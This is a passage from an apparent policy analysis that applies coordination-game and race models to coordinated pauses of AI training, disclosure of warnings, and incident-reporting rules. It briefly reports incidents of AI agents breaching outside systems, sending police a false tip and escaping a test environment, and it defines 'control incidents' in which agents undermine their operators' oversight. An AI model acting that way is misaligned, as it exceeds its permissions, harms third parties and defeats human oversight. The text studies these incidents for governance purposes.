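| 0.5 | 0% | 12% | 23% |
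| 0.65 | 0% | 34% | 36% |
| 0.75 | 100% | 57% | 47% |
| 0.9 | 100% | 92% | 71% |

If every danger level from 0 to 1 is equally likely, a halt takes hold 30 percent of the time in all three columns. The reports produce some halts at moderate danger and prevent about as many at high danger. The more accurate report has the larger effect because actors rely on it more and so share more of its error. *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information* (Angeletos and Pavan, 2007) likewise finds that complementarity makes actions more sensitive to public information and increases aggregate volatility. If the harm to people outside the laboratories grows with the danger, replacing halts at 0.9 with as many halts at 0.5 increases that harm.

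This is a reason not to rely on one noisy report, but it supports secrecy less than it appears to. Without a report, actors in the model always halt on the correct side of 0.70 because their many independent errors average out. The errors of five laboratories with similar tests would not reliably average out. The calculation also assumes that the actors already have private evidence, and a laboratory that had never tested for the danger would learn much more from a report.

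Publication might also reduce the amount of private evidence. Morris and Shin note that people who put less weight on their own information have less reason to gather it, so laboratories might run fewer tests if they expected a published evaluation to determine what everyone did. They also find that the overreaction to public information reverses when actions are strategic substitutes. People then rely too much on private information because they want to avoid doing what everyone else does.

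### Public signals that arise from behaviour

Some public signals arise without anybody deciding to publish evidence. If laboratories announce their pauses, the number of pauses is a public signal of how alarmed they are. In one of Angeletos and Werning's models, everyone sees a noisy measure of how many actors are attacking. The error in what this measure reveals about the underlying state equals the error in the private signals multiplied by the noise in the count.

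Publishing a count of the actors that have halted reverses the effect of better private tests. When tests are accurate, the number of actors that halt depends closely on the danger, so even a rough count reveals a lot about it. For example, if the count has a noise of 1, then when half the actors halt, the published figure falls between 16 and 84 percent only about two thirds of the time. With a private test error of 0.5, this count signals the danger with an error of 0.5 too, the ratio α/√β is 2, and there is a single equilibrium. If the private error falls to 0.1, so does the error in the count, and the ratio rises to 10, which allows several equilibria. With a published report whose error stayed fixed at 0.5, the same improvement in private tests would have lowered the ratio from 2 to 0.4.

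In this version, each laboratory has only one best response to any given count, but more than one count can occur at the same danger level. If laboratories see a high count, enough of them halt to produce that count, whereas fewer halt if they see a low one. Angeletos and Werning concede that letting actors respond to decisions made at the same moment conflicts with standard game theory. They report similar results when a first group acts on private evidence alone and a second group sees a noisy public count of the first group's decisions. In Dasgupta's model of delay, by contrast, each late mover has a separate private reading of the earlier halts, and the equilibrium remains unique.

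Market prices can have the same effect. In another of Angeletos and Werning's models, the actors trade an asset before deciding whether to attack, and its price reflects what they know. Halving the error in private signals reduces the error in the price to a quarter, so more accurate private information again leads to several equilibria. Even while the equilibrium is unique, less noise can make the outcome depend more on random shocks to the asset's supply.

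The price result is harder to apply to AI than the result about visible halts. In the model, the traders themselves later decide whether to attack, whereas laboratories do not reveal their test results by trading. Angeletos and Werning also show that if the asset's value depends partly on something unrelated to the danger, and that noise does not shrink, the equilibrium becomes unique again as private signals become very accurate. The share prices of AI companies depend partly on interest rates and demand for their products, so a fall in price would be an ambiguous warning.

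## Who should disclose warnings, in what form and when?

When a warning is public, each laboratory learns about the danger and also knows that the others have heard the same warning, so whoever issues it can influence whether they halt (pause the training of new models). Economists have worked out how a well-informed authority should word and time such statements, mostly for authorities that want to prevent a collective action, such as a bank run. An AI evaluator would instead want to bring about a collective halt, but only when the danger is real.

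### Announcements to one group at a time

Basak and Zhou (2020), in *Diffusing Coordination Risk*, consider a borrower whose debts fall due on different dates. Creditors decide in turn whether to withdraw their money, without seeing what earlier creditors did. The borrower survives if its financial strength at least equals total withdrawals. At each date a public "viability test" shows whether the borrower is still viable. If the tests are frequent enough, the only equilibrium in cutoff strategies is one in which no creditor withdraws from a borrower that has passed the latest test, however bad the creditor's private signal.

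The argument works backward from the last group. After the final test, only this group can still make the borrower fail, and because it is small, it can do so only if the borrower is already close to failing. Even a worried creditor thinks that unlikely, so nobody in the last group withdraws. The group before it can rely on this, so it faces the same small risk and doesn't withdraw either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier group.

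The result carries over to the many-actor model if the halt replaces the borrower and continuing to train replaces withdrawing. The halt takes hold when the share of actors that continue is at most θ, just as the borrower survives when withdrawals do not exceed its strength. The viability test then becomes an announcement that the halt can still take hold.

Suppose that halting costs 0.7, private signals have an error of 0.1, and the actors decide in ten equal groups, with an announcement before each. An actor in the last group whose signal is at the cutoff then puts the probability of success above 71 percent, whatever the cutoff is and whatever earlier groups did. That is more than the 70 percent it needs to halt, so the whole group halts, and so does every group before it. The equilibrium threshold falls from 0.7 to 0, which is the efficient threshold for the actors.

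Five groups would not be enough, because the probability could then be as low as 56 percent. If the error in the private signals were 0.01, the design would need more than 90 groups, which is impossible with only five or ten laboratories. The announcements are also harder to produce than in finance, where everyone can see whether a borrower has defaulted. An agency could say whether a halt was still possible only if it had measured the danger and knew which laboratories were still training.

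### An alert worth waiting for

In *Panics and Early Warnings* (Basak and Zhou, 2022), the actors choose when to move. In one example, a country's debt falls due in six months. Foreign investors can pull out at any time, and each withdrawal makes default more likely. Pulling out is final, and waiting costs a little. In the general model, the collapse can come only after a shock whose date is uncertain.

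The authority promises a "timely disaster alert". Soon after the start, it announces whether the country is bound to default, given its finances and the money that has already left. An investor who would leave whatever the announcement does better to leave at once, so anyone who waits must intend to follow it. If there is no alert, everyone who waited stays. The authority has already counted those who left, so the country survives and investors can rely on the absence of an alert.

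Investors have a reason to wait because each has some doubt about whether the country will default, and waiting keeps them from abandoning one that survives. If the announcement comes soon enough, a default in the meantime is very unlikely, so this benefit outweighs the risk of waiting. Waiting for the alert and then following it is the only rationalizable strategy, meaning the only one left after eliminating those that rational players wouldn't use. The proof requires investors to be rational and to believe that the others are, but it doesn't require common knowledge of rationality.

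For AI, the effect of such an alert depends on what the authority wants to protect. If it protects continued development, the alert comes only when development would collapse even if no laboratory halted. In the many-actor model, that happens only at danger levels above 1. Everyone would wait for the alert, so the threshold would rise from 0.7 to 1. This would help customers who might abandon a safe service because of a false rumour, but laboratories would keep training through almost any real danger.

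If the authority protects the halt instead, laboratories postpone their next training runs for a few days while an agency checks whether a halt can work. Suppose a laboratory thinks there is only a 10 percent chance that a halt can work. Starting its run immediately is worth 0. Waiting, and halting only if the agency confirms that a halt will work, is worth 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.03, minus the loss from the delay. If the delay is short enough, waiting is therefore better, and the threshold falls to 0, as it did with ten groups.

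Some of the assumptions fit AI laboratories reasonably well. Few laboratories could be certain whether a halt would succeed, so the necessary doubt probably exists. The assumption that attacks are final fits less well, since a laboratory can cancel a training run after starting it. The most demanding requirement is that the alert take account of what everyone has already done. Basak and Zhou note that many real early-warning systems don't do this, and that people may then not wait for the warning. An agency that published only a danger rating, without knowing who had started training, would have the same weakness.

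### Halts only when the danger is real

Reversed this way, both designs produce a halt at every danger level where a halt could succeed, including 0.1. An evaluator who wanted to stop only dangerous work would not welcome this, but the laboratories in the model would, because each gains 0.3 from joining a successful halt.

The evaluator could instead set a threshold in advance and announce only whether the danger exceeds it, issuing an alert if it does. In the many-actor model, with a cost of 0.7 and an error of 0.1 in private signals, any threshold from about 0.55 to 0.70 leads all the actors to halt if there is an alert and none to halt if there isn't. The alert works because it rules out the low danger levels at which a halt would need almost every actor to take part, and because every actor knows that the others have heard it.

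With a criterion of 0.4, everyone halting after an alert is still an equilibrium, but no longer the only one. A single alert also does less when private tests are more accurate. With an error of 0.01, the criterion must be at least about 0.68 to make halting the only equilibrium, so the alert barely improves on having none. This agrees with earlier research, summarized by Basak and Zhou, in which one-off announcements could not prevent every panic. An evaluator that wanted halts at lower danger levels would need something closer to their repeated or timed announcements.

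These calculations assume that the evaluator never makes a mistake. If it can err, its alert is a noisy public signal, and an error misleads all the laboratories at once.

According to the same earlier research, the best one-off announcement removes people's uncertainty about what others will do but leaves them unsure about the underlying state. An agency could therefore coordinate a halt with a yes-or-no statement and keep details of the failed tests confidential, which matters if those details would help someone misuse the systems.

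### Precautions that reveal information

Authorities can also disclose what they know through their actions. *The Welfare Effects of Policy Signalling in a Regime Change Game* models a policymaker who knows how strong the status quo is and can lower the payoff from attacking it, though doing so also lowers the policymaker's own payoff. In the equilibria the paper constructs, the policymaker intervenes only when the status quo is of intermediate strength, because defending a very weak one is not worth the loss and a very strong one does not need protection. Anyone who sees an intervention concludes that the status quo is not too weak, and nobody attacks.

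The paper also informally discusses the opposite inference, that a heavy police presence may suggest a leader is afraid and so encourage further protest. Its formal equilibrium does not contain this effect, so the claim that protective action signals danger has less support than the theorem. The paper also raises the possibility that a policymaker would be better off without detailed knowledge, because its actions would then reveal less.

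Both inferences are possible in the case of AI. Suppose a government with access to secret test results suddenly disconnects AI agents from its own networks. Laboratories would probably take this as a sign of serious danger, even if the government said nothing. If the government instead offered subsidies to laboratories that kept training, the laboratories might conclude that it expected development to survive any attempted halt. A government that took precautions without explaining them would leave each laboratory to guess how the others had interpreted the precautions.

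### Why a rival may not believe a warning

The authorities in these models know the state of the world and report it truthfully. Laboratories that warn each other lack a reputation for honesty, and each might gain if its rival slowed down, so they may distrust each other's warnings. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, treats this distrust as an obstacle to joint action, along with the hysteresis trap, in which fear of losing the race keeps laboratories from acting. Because of this trap, laboratories might not act together even if they all believed a warning.

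A warning can lose most of its value if the recipient suspects that the sender chose which results to show. Suppose a laboratory shows its rival two alarming results from tests that are right 70 percent of the time, and the rival previously thought the design was as likely to be misaligned as not. If the laboratory ran only those two tests, the rival should be 84 percent sure that the design is misaligned. If the rival suspects that the laboratory ran ten tests and picked two alarming results, it should be only 54 percent sure, because even a safe design would produce at least two alarming results in ten tests 85 percent of the time.

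The paper finds that warnings are most credible to a rival that can nearly verify them, probably because such a rival would soon catch an exaggeration. The leading laboratory may therefore be both the first to find a danger and the one whose warnings are hardest to check. Warnings about unreleased systems are even harder to check. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, for example, assumes that rivals can observe a firm's internal capabilities only after a lag.

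A laboratory could make its warnings easier to believe by registering its tests before running them, or by letting an independent evaluator repeat them. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes a system that would rely less on any single laboratory's honesty. It would pool reports and send a signal when, for instance, several laboratories crossed a previously declared dangerous-capability threshold within the same period. It would also send one if the same type of jailbreak, a method of getting round a model's safeguards, worked against systems at two or more laboratories. Pooling would bring together evidence that individual laboratories cannot interpret alone, although they could still hide results from the system.

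Even a credible warning can backfire if the payoffs are those of a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that a limited disaster would speed up a winner-takes-all race if the players thought their own prospects were better than their rivals'. A report that blamed one laboratory's carelessness could encourage that belief, while evidence of a flaw shared by all the laboratories' systems would give them less reason to hold it.

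### A proposal for coordinated pauses

Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposed that a developer whose model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities should pause certain research and development and notify the other developers, who would pause related work too. They would resume only after analysing the capability and putting adequate safeguards in place. The paper covers a voluntary version backed by public pressure, an agreement among developers, a single auditor for all of them, and a legal requirement.

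Unlike confidential briefings, the notification would give developers a shared warning, provided that each knew the others had received it. But the scheme relies on the developer with the failed test, who has the most to lose, to report it. A common auditor would reduce this problem and could also apply the same tests to everyone, giving rivals less reason to suspect selective evidence.

Competition law is another obstacle, because laboratories that agree to pause are competitors agreeing to hold back their products. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) reports that laboratories worry that even safety work could draw antitrust scrutiny, and quotes Anthropic's request for regulators to explain which kinds of coordination the law allows.

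### What reporting rules require

Existing rules mostly require laboratories to inform governments rather than each other. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, found no general duty under American law to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. Publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. This public disclosure could create common knowledge, but an alarming evaluation that affected no customers might not count as material.

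California's law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish how they assess the risk that their systems will escape human control or help someone develop a biological weapon. It also requires them to report certain incidents. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that reporting deadlines in SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice depend on an incident's severity, whereas New York's RAISE Act sets a deadline of 72 hours.

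Developers that sign the EU code must report a serious incident to the authorities within 2 to 15 days, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). They must then send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The reports must cover the chain of events, the model's involvement and the root cause. Investigators may need all of this detail, but laboratories would need far less to coordinate a halt.

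In July 2026, OpenAI agents breached the AI company Hugging Face, and the incident exposed gaps in both California's and the EU's reporting rules. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, reports that California officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified EU authorities, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation or routine sharing of lessons with other developers. The public learned of this and similar incidents through outside researchers, government evaluators and voluntary statements by the companies involved.

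GovAI recommends that mandatory reporting cover near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) also counts an event as an incident if it could have caused harm but did not. These reports may be the most valuable for coordination because they arrive before a disaster and concern systems that a pause in training could still affect.

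The American government moved towards faster reporting in October 2026. Hoefer (2026), in the opinion article *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, reports that the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said developers must disclose incidents immediately. The Force then asked an official to design a process for reporting incidents to the federal government. The next day, the standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published voluntary practices for incidents during training and evaluation.

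The practices define a "control incident" as one in which an agent, without instructions, takes significant actions that undermine its operator's limits or oversight. An incident counts even if nobody outside the company is harmed, but not if the actions result mainly from an outsider's manipulation. This exclusion makes reports more informative about misalignment, because other laboratories can learn less from a tricked system about what their own systems might do unprompted. The practices also set up channels for sharing near misses with the three agencies, and recommend that developers keep tamper-resistant logs and strengthen controls before restarting a system.

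Singapore made a similar demand on 13 October. Its coordinating minister for national security said that Singapore and other countries had asked the major AI companies to share details of incidents immediately. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*, OpenAI promised to alert affected agencies and organizations in the country as soon as it was confident that an incident had occurred, but did not accept a deadline.

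| Scheme | Who receives the warning | How fast | What rivals learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Coordinated Pausing* (proposal) | Other developers | When a model fails the tests | That a dangerous capability exists |
| California's SB 53 | State officials | Depends on severity | Published risk assessments |
| EU code of practice | EU authorities | 2 to 15 days | Nothing routinely |
| US task force's demand | Federal officials | Immediately | No stated duty to tell them |
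| Singapore's request | Governments | Immediately | No stated duty to tell them |

### How fast is fast enough?

A disclosure deadline that starts when a laboratory discovers an incident does not shorten the time before discovery. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health-statistics portal in June 2026. OpenAI identified the breach in August and notified the government on 10 September by emailing a public mailbox. Hoefer describes a case at Anthropic in which a model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip in July. The company detected it only in late September and told the police in early October, so most of the delay came before detection. Better monitoring inside laboratories might therefore speed up warnings more than a shorter deadline would.

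Speed can also conflict with accuracy. OpenAI's Chris Lehane told reporters that some governments want a deep analysis first, while others want to know as soon as the company does. Early, uncertain information does little damage in a confidential report, because officials can ask for more. A public report is harder to correct, since each laboratory relies on it partly because it expects the others to. A sensible compromise would be an immediate report to an agency, followed by a public statement once the agency had checked the evidence against a criterion announced beforehand.

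### Confidential reports and public ones

A confidential report gives an agency evidence but does not create common knowledge among laboratories. For example, the 2025 proposal *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* would have developers quickly tell their home governments about potentially catastrophic risks that emerge from AI-accelerated research. A government could then order a halt or change laboratories' incentives to halt. But if it only filed the report, every other laboratory would still be deciding based on its own private signal.

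Confidentiality makes people more willing to report. *AI incident reporting a regulatory review* describes the American aviation reporting system, which lets anyone report a near miss to NASA. Its success in reducing deaths has been credited to reporting that is confidential, voluntary and free of punishment. Candour is also risky for AI companies. Hoefer points out that a report showing what engineers knew and when could help a plaintiff or prosecutor. GovAI suggests trying out legal protection for developers that report early and candidly.

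An agency could combine the advantages of both by collecting detailed reports in confidence and publishing only a short statement about the danger. But it would have to publish reliably, because laboratories would also draw conclusions from its silence. Suppose it had promised an alert whenever the danger exceeded 0.6. At a danger of 0.75 and a cost of 0.7, the laboratories in the many-actor model would halt if there were no agency. If they trusted the agency and it said nothing, perhaps because of political pressure or a slow review, they would conclude that the danger did not exceed 0.6 and continue training.

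## What changes when the actors are few, unequal and able to watch each other?

The many-actor model assumes that no single actor's choice affects the outcome, but only a handful of laboratories train the most advanced AI systems. If one of the largest paused the training of new models, its rivals would probably hear of it, and fewer of them would then have to join to complete the halt.

Having few actors changes the equilibrium threshold even when they are all the same size. Suppose that five equal laboratories play the game with a cost of halting of 0.7 and very accurate private signals. A laboratory at the cutoff thinks it equally likely that zero, one, two, three or four others will halt. At a danger level just above 0.6, the halt needs two laboratories, so it succeeds if at least one other joins. The probability of that is 80 percent, which is above the 70 percent the laboratory requires.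 Just below 0.6, the halt needs three laboratories, and the probability falls to 60 percent. The equilibrium threshold is therefore 0.60 rather than 0.70, because each laboratory knows that its own halt counts toward the number needed.

At danger levels above 0.8, a halt by one of the five laboratories is enough for the shutdown to succeed, so each would halt whatever the others did. Large actors can therefore create an upper dominance region, which is hard to justify when actors are small. This holds only if one laboratory's halt could turn investors or governments against the rest when the danger was extreme.

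### One large trader

*Does One Soros Make a Difference?* (Corsetti, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2004) examines the same question about size among currency speculators. In its model, a fixed exchange rate collapses if traders sell enough of the currency. One large trader can sell a sizeable share of the total, and many small traders can sell the rest. Each trader has a private signal of the economy's strength, and the large trader's signal may be more or less accurate than the others'.

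"Does One Soros Make a Difference?" models currency attacks and shows that a large trader makes the small ones more willing to attack, even if nobody sees what it does. The size of this effect depends on what the large trader knows. When all the signals are precise, an attack becomes more likely as the large trader's information improves relative to the small traders'. A slight increase in the large trader's size can make an attack less likely, but never less likely than it would be without a large trader. Its influence is much greater if it trades first and the others see its position.

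Corsetti and colleagues show how a large actor could tip a collective decision, but the historical evidence that any has done so is less clear. After the Asian crisis of 1997, the International Monetary Fund concluded that hedge funds had followed other investors rather than led them. A later international study group could not agree on whether large traders had played a pivotal role.

### When a large laboratory halts or refuses in public

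In the many-actor model, suppose that one laboratory holds a share *w* of the total weight, measured perhaps by its computing power or its influence on investors. It announces a halt before the others decide. The remaining actors are small and hold 1 − *w* between them, so the critical-share condition becomes:

w + (1 − w)·Φ(√β(θ* − x*)) = 1 − θ*

The indifference condition still requires a small actor at the cutoff to give the halt a probability *k* of succeeding, where *k* is the cost of halting. At the threshold, a share 1 − *k* of the small actors therefore halt. Substituting this into the first condition gives θ* = (1 − w)k. With a cost of 0.7 and a weight of 30 percent, the threshold falls from 0.70 to (1 − 0.3) × 0.7 = 0.49.

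If the large laboratory announces that it will not halt, the small actors have to supply the whole critical share:

(1 − w)(1 − k) = 1 − θ*

The threshold is then 1 − 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.79. At danger levels between 0.49 and 0.79, the large laboratory's choice decides whether the halt succeeds. The width of this range always equals the laboratory's weight, so a laboratory with half of the total weight would decide the outcome between 0.35 and 0.85.

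A public halt lowers the threshold by 0.21, whereas a refusal raises it by only 0.09. At the threshold without a large actor, actors with 70 percent of the weight do not halt, so the others could count on only 30 percent of the large laboratory's 30 percent weight. A public halt adds the remaining 70 percent of that weight, while a refusal removes the 30 percent they were counting on. If the cost of halting were 0.3, a public halt would lower the threshold by 0.09 and a refusal would raise it by 0.21. A public halt therefore helps most when the cost of halting is high, which is also when the laboratory has most to lose by halting.

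These calculations leave out what the small actors can learn about the danger from the large laboratory's move. If they know that the laboratory has measured the danger exactly and gains from halting only if the halt succeeds, they can infer that it will halt only when it foresees success. Every small actor that sees it halt therefore joins, whatever its own signal, and the threshold falls to 0, the efficient level for the actors.

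The table summarizes the cases for a laboratory with 30 percent of the weight and a cost of 0.7. The results for simultaneous decisions apply when the errors in all the private warnings are very small.

| What the large laboratory does | Equilibrium threshold |
|---|---|
| There is no large laboratory | 0.70 |
| Decides with the others, with much less accurate tests | 0.70 |
| Decides with the others, with equally accurate tests | 0.62 |
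| Decides with the others, with much more accurate tests | 0.49 |
| Halts publicly first, revealing nothing about the danger | 0.49 |
| Refuses publicly, revealing nothing about the danger | 0.79 |
| Moves publicly first, knowing the danger exactly | 0 |

A real leader would probably fall between the last case and the two above it, because its rivals could not be sure why it had halted or refused. If it refused only because it wanted to protect its profits, but they thought it refused because its tests were reassuring, they might give up on a halt that could have succeeded.

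### Two firms that see each other stop

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh replace the crowd with two firms that know the hazard and choose when to stop development permanently. They study how far the technology advances before both firms have stopped, first assuming that each firm sees immediately when the other stops.

Development becomes riskier as the technology advances. Eventually the technology reaches a ceiling, the point at which a firm would stop even if it expected its rival's technology to stay frozen. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too. Since either firm can end the race, and both prefer a joint stop to racing on, neither goes past the ceiling. This argument uses backward induction, which works out the last decision first, and it extends to more than two firms. The technology also advances at least as far as a monopolist would take it.

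Perfect visibility solves the coordination problem at the ceiling, but competition determines how high the ceiling is, so a race that ends there can still be very dangerous. In one of the paper's examples, two firms share a growing prize, and the hazard starts at 0.2 a year and grows exponentially at a rate of 0.4 a year. If the shares are equal whatever the firms do, both stop after about 1.0 years, and the probability of disaster by then is 22 percent. If a firm's share depends moderately on its lead, there is an equilibrium in which both race for about 3.5 years, and the probability rises to 78 percent.

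### Slow news and doubts about the rival

If news of a stop arrives late, a firm that stops first loses ground while its rival continues, and the danger remains. Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with a constant hazard of 1 a year, which means a 63 percent chance of disaster in any full year of racing. A joint stop is then worth 10 years of current profit, racing forever is worth 1.2, and stopping while the rival never does is worth 0.7.

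With these numbers, racing forever is an equilibrium only if news of a stop takes more than 15 years to arrive on average. At the lowest hazard the example allows, just above 0.5 a year, the average delay must still exceed five years. Delays of weeks or months would therefore not sustain an endless race in this example, but they would prolong a finite one, because each firm prefers to confirm that the other has stopped before stopping itself. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, when news is fast enough, the technology overshoots the ceiling by an amount that shrinks roughly in proportion to the average delay.

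Doubt about the rival is a more serious obstacle. Suppose each firm thinks that the other may be a type that never stops, and news takes two years on average. With the same payoffs, the results depend on the probability that each assigns to the other being rational:

| Probability that the rival is rational | Equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below 9% | Every equilibrium is an endless race |
| 9% to 17% | Stopping at once and racing forever are both equilibria |
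| Above 17% | Both racing forever is no longer an equilibrium |

In the third range, two rational firms may still hold out against each other, but this risk falls quickly as trust grows. If each thinks the other is 50 percent likely to be rational, the probability that they race forever is at most 4 percent.

Faster detection gives a firm more reason to stop first, because a rational rival will follow sooner, but it also reduces the loss from racing on until the rival's stop is confirmed. This second effect can make a planned joint stop unsustainable. If the probability that a rival is rational is about 8 percent, a joint stop is one of the equilibria when news of a stop takes more than 2.3 years to arrive. When it takes between seven months and 2.3 years, every equilibrium is an endless race. Below seven months, stopping first becomes worthwhile and the endless race is no longer an equilibrium.

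With these payoffs, faster news does such harm only when the probability is between about 7 and 12 percent. The example is therefore a weak argument against monitoring AI laboratories, unless they trust each other very little. But it does show that a verification system just good enough to make waiting attractive could disappoint. In the many-actor model with delay, by contrast, the option to wait makes a halt easier.

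### Slowing down without stopping for good

A laboratory can usually restart a training run. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models two firms that can change speed at any time. Both can avoid the danger by "pacing", meaning neither gets ahead of safety research.

Suppose a firm's profits grow at a rate of 50 percent a year if it develops at full speed, and fall at a rate of 25 percent a year if its rival does. Safety research advances at half the firms' maximum speed, and the hazard is the same whenever capabilities are ahead of it. Racing together instead of pacing together then adds 12.5 percentage points to annual profit growth (half of 50 minus 25). Racing alone adds 25 points to the growth of a firm's own profits. These figures give the two critical hazards:

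- Below 0.125 a year, the firms earn more by racing together, and permanent pacing is not an equilibrium.
- Between 0.125 and 0.25, both prefer to pace together, but each still races if it expects the other to race whatever happens.
- Above 0.25, a firm would hold back for a while even beside a rival that always raced, so unconditional racing is no longer an equilibrium.

The middle range of hazard is wider when each firm's progress takes more profit from the other. A firm may lose little by trying restraint. In one example with a hazard in that range, a leading firm that slows down until its racing rival catches up, and then races again, earns 98 percent of what it would have earned by racing throughout. Two firms that start level and pace together earn 16 percent more than if they race, but a firm that slows down gets that gain only if its rival also stops racing.

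These results assume that each firm sees the other's capabilities as they develop. But a laboratory can use a model internally for months before it releases it. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a fixed lag before an internal model becomes public and starts to affect profits and risk. A firm can use the lag to race unnoticed and build up a lead that its rival cannot take back. In the middle range, the threat of a race after discovery supports pacing only if the lag is short enough. The table applies their formula to the same numbers, with a discount rate of 30 percent a year:

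| Hazard per year when capabilities are ahead of safety | Longest lag at which pacing is an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| 0.13 | 3 months |
| 0.15 | 1.2 years |
| 0.20 | 4.5 years |
| 0.25 or more | Any lag |

At a hazard of 0.12, pacing is impossible even with no lag. Transparency therefore matters most when the danger is just high enough for the firms to prefer joint restraint. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators working inside each company, for example from the testing organization METR, could shorten or eliminate the lag. This would make pacing possible in more cases but would not guarantee it, because a joint race remains an equilibrium outcome at every lag the model considers.

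Visibility helps here more reliably than in *Racing to Ruin* because the firms use it to detect a rival that has secretly sped up, and can respond by speeding up themselves. In *Racing to Ruin*, firms watch for proof that a rival has stopped for good, which tempts each of them to delay its own stop until it has that proof.

### Hidden capabilities

Information about capabilities can also affect how much danger the actors accept. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) model two states racing for a dangerous military technology. Neither can halt, but each chooses how much safety to give up for performance. The winner uses the technology, and the probability of disaster depends on how much safety the winner kept.

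The model covers three cases. If neither state knows even its own capability, both choose the same level of safety. If each knows only its own, the more capable state is safer because it has performance to spare. When both capabilities are public, safety depends on the gap between them. Suppose that the slightest lead decides the race and that losing is 90 percent as bad as a disaster. Safety runs from 0 to 1 and reduces performance by the same amount. If the leader's capability exceeds its rival's by 0.9, it can be completely safe. With a gap of 0.45, it accepts a 50 percent risk of disaster, and with a gap of 0.09, a 90 percent risk.

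Making capabilities public therefore reduces the danger of a race between unequal states but increases it between near equals. Averaged over all possible gaps in capability, public information reduces risk unless a small lead is very likely to decide the race. In an example from Emery-Xu and colleagues, private information becomes safer than public information once a performance lead of 0.1 wins about 65 percent of the time. When states do not know even their own capabilities, the race is always at least as safe as it is under private information.

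All the states are less careful if the loser's tests can also cause a disaster. The equilibrium level of safety can fall by up to 45 percent when neither state knows its capability, both contribute equally to the risk, and losing is again 90 percent as bad as disaster. Each state bears the full loss of performance from its own caution, but that caution now prevents only part of the danger. This case is closer to that of AI laboratories, since any of them could have a serious accident during development.

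Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their argument with four historical cases, one for each combination of a small or large gap with private or public information. In one case, the Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of long-range missiles in the late 1950s, hoping that the United States would give up the race. The US Air Force believed that it was far behind, and the United States rushed to build more missiles. By the time it discovered the mistake in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The cases do not test the argument, because four selected cases can't show how often the pattern holds.

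The model implies that detailed AI incident reports may have a drawback. A report that an agent escaped from a secure test environment is evidence of danger, but rivals can also use it to judge how capable the agent is. If they learn that they are almost level with its developer, they may cut back on safety. Publicly stating only the level of danger would avoid some of this risk.

### What private evidence of danger would add

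The models differ in what the actors do not know about each other:

| Model | Danger | Capabilities | Actions | Rationality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corsetti and colleagues | Private signals | Known | Hidden, or the large trader's move is public | Common knowledge |
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin* | Known | Known until a rival may have stopped | Stops visible at once or late | Common knowledge, or private |
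| Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | Known | Visible at once, or hidden until deployment | Visible at once, or hidden until deployment | Common knowledge |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Depends on safety choices in a known way | Unknown, private or public | Chosen without seeing the rival's | Common knowledge |

Only the currency model gives actors private signals of the underlying state, and those actors do not compete with one another. In the early-warning model from the ICML 2026 conference, a firm or state has to consider whether its rival has seen more alarming evidence, but this question does not arise in the three race models.

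Private evidence would weaken the backward induction in *Racing to Ruin*, because a firm that stopped could no longer be sure that its rival would also stop. In the example with the ceiling at 3.5 years, suppose the rival believes the hazard is half its true level. If it learns nothing from the first firm's stop, it continues alone until about 4.4 years. The probability of disaster in that extra period is about 60 percent.

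But the rival might take the stop as evidence that the danger was greater than it had thought, and stop sooner itself. A first mover's influence would then depend on whether its rivals thought it was well informed, as in the currency model.

Private signals might also determine which outcome occurs when joint stopping and endless racing are both equilibria. In the simple global game, a laboratory whose signal is at the cutoff believes there is a 50 percent chance that its rival will stop. In the example with two-year delays, a laboratory is willing to stop at once if it believes there is at least a 9 percent chance that its rival will do the same. Uncertainty about the danger could therefore favour stopping over racing in that case.

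That is a conjecture, because the payoffs in *Racing to Ruin* lack an upper dominance region. A firm whose rival never stops does better to race however high the hazard, since stopping alone does not reduce the risk. Elimination from above could not start unless a government was certain to intervene at extreme danger, or news travelled fast enough for a firm to count on its rival following if it stopped.

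## When does the threshold result break down?

The payoffs in *Racing to Ruin* lack an upper dominance region, and AI laboratories may fail to meet the conditions of the threshold theorems in other ways too. Some failures only raise the danger level at which laboratories halt (pause the training of new models). Others bring back multiple equilibria or leave continuing as the only equilibrium.

### Free-riding on other laboratories' halts

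In the many-actor model, an actor that continues gets 0 even when the halt takes hold. But if the halt prevents a catastrophe, the holdouts survive too. Suppose they get a fraction *f* of the benefit that a successful halt brings to participants. An actor that gives the halt a probability *p* of taking hold then expects *p* − *k* from halting and *pf* from continuing, so it halts only if *p* is at least *k*/(1 − *f*). The marginal actor still considers every share of others halting equally likely, so *p* equals θ* at the threshold, and therefore:

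θ* = k/(1 − f)

| Holdouts' share of the benefit (*f*) | Threshold if halting costs 0.3 | Threshold if halting costs 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| 0.2 | 0.375 | 0.875 |
| 0.3 | 0.43 | No halt |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | No halt |
| 0.7 | No halt | No halt |

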